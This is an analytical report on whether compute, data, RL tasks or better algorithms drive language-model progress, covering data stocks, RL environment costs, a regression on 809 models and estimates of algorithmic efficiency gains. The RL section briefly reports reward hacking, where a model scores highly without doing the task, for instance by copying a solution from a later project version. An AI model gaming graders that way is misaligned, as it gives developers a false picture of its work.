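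In a more practical test, the team continued pretraining a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the collection. This comparison favors the ensemble because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings. Changing one of those settings, the batch size, had raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

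Other methods stretch the text less. Xu and colleagues found that hiding random parts of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their training text with computer code without lowering scores on language tasks. They estimated that doubling the data with code and then making four passes over it would be as good as having eight times as much unique data.

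### How much text is left?

Villalobos and colleagues published the most recent full estimate of the stock in June 2024. They estimated the stock of public, human-written text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already accounts for training on the same text several times, so multiplying it by four for repetition would count repetition twice. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

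In November 2022, many of the same researchers forecast an earlier shortage, with high-quality text running out before 2026 (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, *Will we run out of ML data?*). They estimated the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, less than the 15.6 trillion on which Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B. They revised the estimate because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models could learn from several passes over the same text. The size of the stock therefore depends on training methods as well as on how much people have written.

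According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later forecast, public text could plausibly run out before 2027. The forecast gives a growth rate for training sets of 2.7 times a year, while another Epoch AI page gives 3.7 times. Starting from Llama 3.1's training set in July 2024, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2027 at the lower rate and in late 2026 at the higher one.

The amount of compute at which text becomes scarce depends heavily on how much text a model is trained on relative to its size. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the stock of text is enough for a compute-optimal model trained with 5e28 FLOP, 500 times the 1e26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. But developers often train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A model with 200 billion active parameters and as many tokens per parameter as Llama's 8-billion-parameter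 model would need about 380 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock, yet training it would take only about 4.6e26 FLOP.

Some kinds of text are already scarce. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Text in other languages can make up for some of the shortage, according to research reviewed in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

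AI companies have also been buying used books in bulk. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, describes single orders of up to a million books. At 100,000 words each, a million books would contain about 140 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 3.1's training set. An order of that scale can improve the quality of a training set but adds little to its size.

Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio might increase the public stock of training data tenfold or more, but it is uncertain how much they would improve the abilities that people pay for.

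### The supply of tasks for reinforcement learning

An RL task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the model's attempts. Many tasks also need an environment for the model to act in, such as a copy of a website or a software project. As in Khatri's experiments, a model learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts get the same score. As the model improves, it succeeds on every attempt at more of the tasks, so making use of extra RL compute requires new, harder ones.

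Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI developers and companies that build RL environments, for an Epoch AI newsletter. Several wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a new task, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, although a complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a product such as Slack costs about $300,000.

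In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

The difference in spending does not mean that compute brings the higher return. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute on each RL task, so a flawed task that costs $200 can waste 12 times its price in compute. Mechanize argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should therefore pay more for fewer, better tasks. It would profit if they did, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed had similar concerns about quality.

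Interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. On a programming task, for example, it might find the correct solution in a later version of the same project. Preventing this takes many rounds of checking. Interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work was hard. A developer can therefore have spare money and chips but too few good tasks to use them on.

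Demand for expert-made data has grown quickly. The data supplier Snorkel AI increased its revenue 18-fold and tripled its valuation in a year to more than $3.5 billion, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. This is evidence that developers will pay for data while also buying more chips, but one company's growth does not show how much the data improved their models.

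### Can compute be turned into data?

Developers already use models to generate training data on a large scale. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers to generate trillions of tokens of text for R1's RL training. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, which is about 36 trillion a year, more than twice the size of Llama 3.1's training set.

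Training on generated text takes more compute than training on existing text, because a model has to generate the text first. If that model is as large as the one being trained, and a checking program rejects nine passages out of ten, each token the developer keeps takes about 26 operations per parameter, with 20 used to generate ten tokens and six to train on one. A token of existing text takes only six.

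This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with mathematics problems with known answers or software that has to pass tests. The check adds information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts are right. A program can run the check millions of times, so the developer can turn compute into useful training data without having a person judge each attempt.

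Generated text can help even without such a check. Kim and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of the original text and text from another model of the same size, and the new model had a clearly lower loss than the model that generated the text. This is surprising, because a model's output cannot contain more information about the world than the model took in. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to the new model working like an ensemble of two, which gets more out of the original text. They also cite several studies in which rewriting text from the original collection reduced the amount of data needed.

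The original text has to stay in the mixture. Other researchers have found that models trained on their own output can deteriorate, a problem called model collapse. According to 姚, factual and logical errors build up when developers train successive generations of models on text with a lot of generated material.

Compute is harder to turn into data when no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Unit tests, for example, can check whether software behaves correctly but not whether its design is sensible. A second model can grade the answers, but training then rewards any bad answers it wrongly accepts. Epoch AI adds that models can generate only text that reflects what they have learned, which may leave out important abilities. Computing on existing text also cannot reliably supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as the result of a laboratory experiment nobody has run.

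In specialist fields, developers can still reduce human work. 姚 describes how the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center worked with Snorkel AI on a model that identifies patients with HER2-positive disease for clinical trials. Software did much of the labelling, but experts still had to write eight rules for classifying medical records and label 3,200 records by hand, which the team used to check and refine the software's labelling. The finished model was 93% accurate.

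## How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

Larger training runs usually come with newer methods and better data, so comparing two models rarely shows which of the three caused the difference in performance. With hundreds of models, researchers can try to separate the effects statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and infer that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute. That inference is a version of claim C, that no developer can hold the frontier without compute comparable to its rivals', and the percentage alone is not enough to support it.

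### A regression on 809 models

The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and adjusted the scores so that guessing counts as zero. It estimated training compute with the 6ND formula and then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

- y is the adjusted score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 0 at a score of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%.
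- C is training compute, and β is the amount that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds.
- The period term is the same for all models released in one of three periods. It stands for progress in methods that the whole field shares.
- The developer term is the same for all models from one of ten major developers. Smaller developers share a term with others of similar size. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
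- The remainder is whatever is peculiar to the individual model.

This is the same S-curve that describes benchmark scores generally, except that better methods can shift it. Adding δ to the log-odds has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β), a factor called the compute-equivalent gain. For example, the effect of the last period is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so the improvement in shared methods since the first period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.877, or about 7.5.

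| Finding | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Variation in scores that compute explains, all 809 models | 32% |
| The same for the 122 models from major developers | 45% |
| Gain from shared methods between the first and last periods | 7.5 times the compute |
| Largest efficiency gap between developers | 61 times |
| Efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentile of models, within developers | 41 times |
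| Part of the best model's score due to compute, first period | 77% |
| The same for the last period | 88% |

Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation across all models. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models, which explain more of the variation in this sample than compute does.

The 32% measures how much of the variation between models compute explains, not how much extra compute improves a model. If every developer used the same amount of compute, it would explain none of the differences between their models, even if more compute would improve them all. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so differences in compute could explain a lot. But the sample also limits what compute can explain, because most of the data came from a public leaderboard on which 770 of the models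 were versions of just 211 pretrained models. The team gave each version the compute of its pretrained model, so compute cannot explain differences in score between versions of the same model.

### What more compute does to a score

The value of β measures the return more directly, and the table applies it to three starting scores. The last column uses 0.467, the lower value that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger half of the major developers' models.

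| Starting score | 10% more compute | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute | Ten times, larger models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.5% | 24% | 35% | 29% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 56% | 69% | 61% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 92% | 95% | 93% |

Ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%, but a score of 90% to only about 95%. With 10% more compute, a score of 50% becomes about 51%. The estimate of β is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 1.17, so ten times the compute could raise a score of 50% to between 60% and 76%.

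For a frontier developer, the last column is probably the better guide. Its lower slope could mean that compute brings smaller gains for larger models, even when measured in log-odds. It could also come from poor data, because random errors in the compute figures flatten a fitted line, and the figures for large closed models are the least reliable.

The lower slope also raises the estimated value of methods, measured in compute. Among these larger models, the effect of the last period is 0.799. Dividing that by the slope of 0.467 gives 1.71 orders of magnitude, a compute-equivalent gain of about 51 times instead of 7.5. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 61 models. But the 7.5 is an average over hundreds of mostly small models, and it may be far too low for frontier models.

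### How compute comes to explain 88% of a score

The frontier result compares the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B had an adjusted score of 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 had 84.6%. According to the team's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute.

| Source of the change | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 5,000 times the compute | +2.9 |
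| Shared methods (7.5 times) | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The gain from compute is about four times the gain from shared methods. For a model starting at 50%, compute alone would raise the score to 95%, and shared methods alone would raise it to 67%. Compute accounts for more than the whole rise, which is possible because the effect of the individual models is negative. The equation predicts a score of about 15% for Llama 2 70B and about 90% for GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B did much better than predicted and GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse, so the actual rise was smaller.

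The 77% and 88% come from a different calculation, which divides up each model's score separately. This calculation needs a starting point for compute, because a logarithm has no natural zero. Starting from about 1e18 FLOP reproduces both figures. Starting from 1e22 FLOP, still less than any serious competitor uses, gives 52% and 81%, and starting from a single FLOP gives 93% and 95%. The percentages have little meaning by themselves, because there is no basis in the data for choosing one of these starting points over another.

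MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an introduction to the study from the team's own research group, states that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. The calculation does not compare rival companies, such as OpenAI and Google, at the same date, so it does not show that compute accounts for most of the gap between them, although the statement could be misread that way.

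### How much compute did the models use?

The changes in log-odds depend on the compute figures, though not on a starting point. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for GPT-4.5, so the team used 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) FLOP, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The site's author, Alan D. Thompson (not the Thompson who co-wrote the study), calculates compute from an estimate of a model's parameters and an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters.

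Other estimates are much lower. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that comes to between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP. The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* uses a similar method and arrives at about 3e26. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to the model, as saying that it had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e26. The team's figure for GPT-4.5 is almost nine times Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, which was released in the same month and was the first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch's database.

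The table shows how the result changes with the estimate, keeping β at 0.789.

| Compute of GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Increase over Llama 2 70B | Part of the rise in log-odds due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4e27 (used in the study) | 5,000 times | More than 100% |
| 5.6e26 (Epoch's largest cluster, longest run) | 670 times | 88% |
| 2.1e26 (ten times GPT-4) | 250 times | 74% |
| 1.2e26 (Epoch's smallest cluster, shortest run) | 150 times | 67% |

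Compute remains the largest contributor in every row. Correcting the figures for all the large closed models would probably also make the fitted line steeper, which would restore some of compute's lost share.

Epoch AI's list of large models gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4e25 FLOP, but Epoch inferred that figure, like those for several other closed models, from benchmark scores. Using it to test whether compute explains benchmark scores would be circular.

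Mertens and colleagues knew that the LifeArchitect figures were weak, so they repeated the analysis without the models that depended on them. The best remaining model of the last period was DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute still contributed 1.5 to the log-odds, more than any other factor. This check is also flawed, because the team's compute figure for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is what the 6ND formula gives if all of the model's roughly 670 billion parameters count. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 37 billion active parameters.

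*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that pretraining DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model built on V3, took about 3e24 FLOP. By that estimate, DeepSeek used less than four times as much compute as Meta did for Llama 2 70B, whereas the team's figures imply about 80 times as much. Compute would then account for about 0.4 of a total rise of 1.8, or roughly a quarter. The paper prints a total of 2.5 for this comparison, which does not match the two scores. Counting every parameter attributes to compute a saving that came from the model's design.

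Compute explains most of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but little of the improvement from Llama 2 to DeepSeek's model of early 2025. OpenAI had far more chips than DeepSeek, and GPT-4.5 scored higher. Yet DeepSeek achieved nearly three quarters of GPT-4.5's gain over Llama 2, measured in log-odds, with roughly a hundredth of the compute.

### How much do developers differ?

The 61-fold gap between developers is between the most efficient companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, and small developers, many of them non-profit. On the same measure, DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient as those small developers, so the largest gap between two major developers is about 27-fold.

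The estimates for the companies at the frontier are too imprecise to rank them. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of a small developer, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise. The study has only a few models from each of these companies and relies on outside guesses for their compute. It provides good evidence that some developers get much more from their compute than others, but not that OpenAI gets more than Anthropic.

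Below the frontier, better methods clearly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. Google's Flan-UL2 reached an adjusted score of 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Shared methods and the developer's own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. When small developers were included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

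These savings come partly from leaving out earlier training compute. At 10^21.4 FLOP, a model with 4 billion parameters can train on only about 100 billion tokens. That was enough for Minitron because Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, and the figure doesn't include the compute used to train that model. A developer starting from scratch would need the larger model first.

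The 41-fold spread within developers, which remains after accounting for compute, developer and release period, is perhaps the most useful number for judging a single training run. Some of it reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for conversation may do badly on an exam. On MATH Level 5, which developers can train for specifically, the spread was 186-fold, and the gain from shared methods was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Compute's share of the best mathematics score fell from 75% to 73%, while its share on MMLU-Pro rose.

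### Better models or better preparation?

The gains from method may be overstated. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effect of training models on the kind of task that a benchmark uses. A model that has practised thousands of other multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice exam, even if it has seen none of the exam's questions and knows no more about the subjects.

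One study split 56 pretrained models into older and newer groups at November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text. At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point or less on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from chance.

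Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the team gave the practice material only to older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it. This lead was similar to that of the newer models. In the second, the team rewrote ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage, as multiple-choice questions. Newer models then led by 11 to 12 points, though the questions required the same knowledge as before.

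Practice reduced the lead on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that Mertens and colleagues used, from 3.6 to 2.4 points. The practice questions mostly had four options while MMLU-Pro has ten, and when the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. If practice also accounted for a third of the gain from shared methods in the regression, that gain would fall from 7.5-fold to roughly fourfold.

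The timing in the regression fits this account. The period effect is 0.702 for models released from October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for later ones, so all of the measured progress in shared methods came between the first and second periods, when the new training practices were spreading. This could be a coincidence, and three broad periods are too few to tell.

Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the practice and 95% after it. Unequal preparation had been hiding part of the relationship between compute and scores. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested no model larger than Llama 2 70B, so their result may not hold for frontier models, whose developers all prepare them thoroughly.

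### From explaining scores to deciding who leads

Compute strongly predicts broad exam performance across models whose compute differs by factors of hundreds or thousands, and this holds after all of these corrections. It also agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the ceiling on MMLU-Pro scores at a given amount of compute hardly moved as newer models appeared. But concluding that extra compute decides who leads would take several more steps.

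A company that can afford more chips can usually afford better data and better researchers too. The developer term removes these advantages only if they stay constant. If a company's data and staff improved while its training runs grew, the regression attributes the resulting gains to compute, because no other term in the equation can account for them.

The effects of compute and method may not be separable. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope changed over time, as it would if newer methods made better use of large amounts of compute. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the same research group, finds that the most important improvements in method depend on scale. If so, a developer with little compute gains little from them, and the progress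 they bring can't be divided into one share due to compute and another due to method.

Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. GPT-4.5 was therefore the best only among non-reasoning models, which OpenAI was already moving beyond. Epoch AI points out that the largest training runs of that time did not always produce the best models, and gives Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as an example.

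The data also don't include prices. Testing Claim B, that compute improves models more than the same spending on anything else, would require knowing what 5,000 times the compute cost and what it cost to find methods worth 7.5 times the compute. Compute could account for most of the improvement in the decomposition even if it cost far more than finding the methods.

Rivals at the same date rarely differ in compute by a factor of thousands, which is the most important point for claim C. Suppose two developers have equally good methods on average, but one uses twice as much compute for its next model. In the regression, doubling compute adds 0.24 to the log-odds. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentile of models from one developer is about 1.27, more than five times as large. If the differences between individual models follow a bell curve with that spread, the developer with more compute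 will have the better model about 63% of the time with twice the compute, and about 87% of the time with ten times the compute.

The spread includes small and specialised models. Flagship models probably vary less, so the true odds should favour the larger developer somewhat more. Even so, one good or bad training run can easily outweigh a twofold advantage in compute. A tenfold advantage usually gives the larger developer the better model, unless the smaller developer has better methods.

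## Can better algorithms replace compute?

A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute could catch up by using methods ten times as efficient. This would require methods to improve that much and to help a small developer as much as a large one. Researchers have good evidence that methods improve quickly, but they have only recently begun to test whether small developers benefit equally, and so far only on very small models.

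### Measuring a method in units of compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to do equally well. For example, by the refitted Chinchilla formula, DeepMind's Gopher would have needed only about 43% of its compute to reach the same loss with a better split between parameters and training text. The better split therefore has a gain of 1/0.43, or about 2.3.

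Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain. A well-divided run of 1e23 FLOP would have an effective compute of 2.3e23 FLOP if the gain were the same at that scale as at Gopher's. But the gain may change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP. An improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same for every compute budget, and scale-dependent if f(C) grows with C.

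### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They used results from hundreds of language models to estimate that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly three times more efficient each year. Compute grew about ten-million-fold. The study covers only pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

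Nobody trained a 2012 model with 2023 compute, so the estimate depends on a statistical model, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, objected that the developers with the best methods may also train the largest models, in which case the estimate may not separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than the study found.

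### Which inventions produced the gain?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced parts of it with older versions one at a time, including the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the way the network keeps track of each token's position. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

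They also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. All the improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlap.

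The experiments did not test mixture-of-experts designs, better data or better tokenizers. Published estimates put the gains from these at about 2x, up to 3x and about 1.6x, respectively. Including them raises the total gain to about 76x, still 290 times too small.

Scale could explain much of the shortfall. The team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to each design's reducible loss. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. But early and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate.

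If the reducible loss is a/C^p for the LSTM and b/C^q for the transformer, setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's gain:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

The gain is constant when p and q are equal, because C cancels out, and it grows with compute when q is larger than p. The table shows what the fitted curves imply at 1.3e22 FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

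| Change of method | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 scaling laws | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 advice on dividing compute | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. Without those two changes, methods would have become only 2.6 times more efficient. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. This gap could come from better data and tokenizers, many small improvements, or errors in the curves.

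By the same reasoning, a developer with very little compute gained much less. At 1e16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring in a decade. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also describes a literature review by Sanderson and colleagues, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

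### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Over that distance, a small error in either exponent produces a large error in the gain. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the ICML website still gives an earlier total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The conclusion about shares is more reliable than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller.

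The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for an older optimizer called SGD. Researchers long considered SGD much worse than the usual optimizer for training transformers, but a later study got it to perform almost as well.

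The experiments did not vary the training data, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now process text heavily, generate some of it, and choose it to suit the tasks they want models to do well. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain those gains more easily than scale-dependent methods, whose advantage grows only as compute increases.

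### Progress compared with what?

Because some algorithmic gains grow with scale, measured progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer for three years but trains it with 4.1 times as much compute each year, the usual growth for notable models. Its method seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, or more than fourfold over the three years, even though it hasn't changed. It shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage stays at a factor of 2.

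The second result holds only if mixture-of-experts designs bring the same gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7 times at 1e22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at 1e20 FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both suggest that scale-dependent methods account for even more of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

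Part of the 22,000-fold gain over the methods of 2012 came from using the transformer with more and more compute. A developer whose compute stops growing would not get that part, so the historical figure does not imply that it can expect threefold gains over its current method every year.

### When does the distinction matter?

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a scenario in which compute hardly grows. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve methods faster and faster on roughly the same stock of chips. In many models, whether this happens depends on a number called r:

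r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next. Estimates of r based on past efficiency growth are too high for this scenario if some of that growth came from adding compute.

Davidson argues that the error depends on how companies measure their progress. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 1e25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3e25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the 2026 methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, the efficiency gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

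The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. In the comparison with LSTMs, compute had grown several thousandfold since the transformer appeared. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months and concludes that scale-dependence is unlikely to be a significant obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Even a modest correction could matter. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, and Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. The numbers in the example are invented, so the real correction could be smaller or larger. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would show how large it is.

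The example also applies to a developer that cannot buy more chips. It would still benefit from new methods, with a gain of 2.5 instead of 3.3 in the first year. But it would not get the extra compute, or the further gain that its rivals get from using the same methods at a larger scale.

### How fast have methods improved recently?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated recent progress using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then related the scores to compute:

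capability = k × log₁₀(C) + b

Here k is the gain in score from ten times the compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation were built with similar methods but different amounts of compute. The team then used k to calculate each model's b from its score and compute.

If k is 10 points and b rises by 8 points a year, methods become 10^(8/10) ≈ 6.3 times more efficient each year. If k is 8 points, the same rise in b makes them 10 times more efficient. The result is therefore very sensitive to k, which the team estimated from only 12 models.

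Epoch AI's main estimate of algorithmic progress was about 6-fold a year, with intervals for different model families running from 2-fold to 50-fold. A different way of fitting the data gave 20-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) has a central estimate of 3-fold a year. Its forecasts assume that investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute would slow that progress too.

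A more direct approach is to compare released models. This means finding the lowest training compute any model has used so far to reach each level of capability, and measuring how quickly that minimum falls. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the median fall across levels is a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is close to 60.

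| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (pretraining only) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Rosetta Stone paper, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Rosetta Stone paper, alternative fit | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Rosetta Stone paper, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Direct comparison of models, 2023–2025 | 16 or nearly 60 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
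| Epoch AI's overall guess, including later training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, the last two are 80% intervals based partly on judgement, and others show how much the estimate varied between models. They overlap so much that the estimates hardly contradict each other. The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods in Mertens and colleagues' regression corresponds to a rate near the low end.

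Inefficient starting models explain little of the figure of 60. Meta and xAI may have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods in Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, in which case any efficient model that later matched them would look like rapid progress. But leaving out both models lowers the average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

The results for individual levels, which range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, show a larger problem. The highest rate comes from a level that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less compute, by outside estimates. Anthropic was already more efficient than xAI, so the comparison measured a difference between companies rather than progress over time.

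Epoch AI doubts that new designs alone could make models ten times more compute-efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks that better data and the fact that efficiency gains depend on scale both help explain this mismatch, but it is not sure they explain all of it.

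### Catching up with a level already reached

Direct comparisons of released models measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Progress at the frontier is instead the additional capability that better methods give the leading developers at a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires estimating how last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute, and usually only the developer has the scaling curves to do that.

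Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that the goal is possible, may learn how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model. One way to use it is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute.

As with Nvidia's Minitron, that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI adds that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not let a developer exceed the capabilities of its largest training runs. A company with few chips can use distillation to follow the frontier, but would need something else to move ahead.

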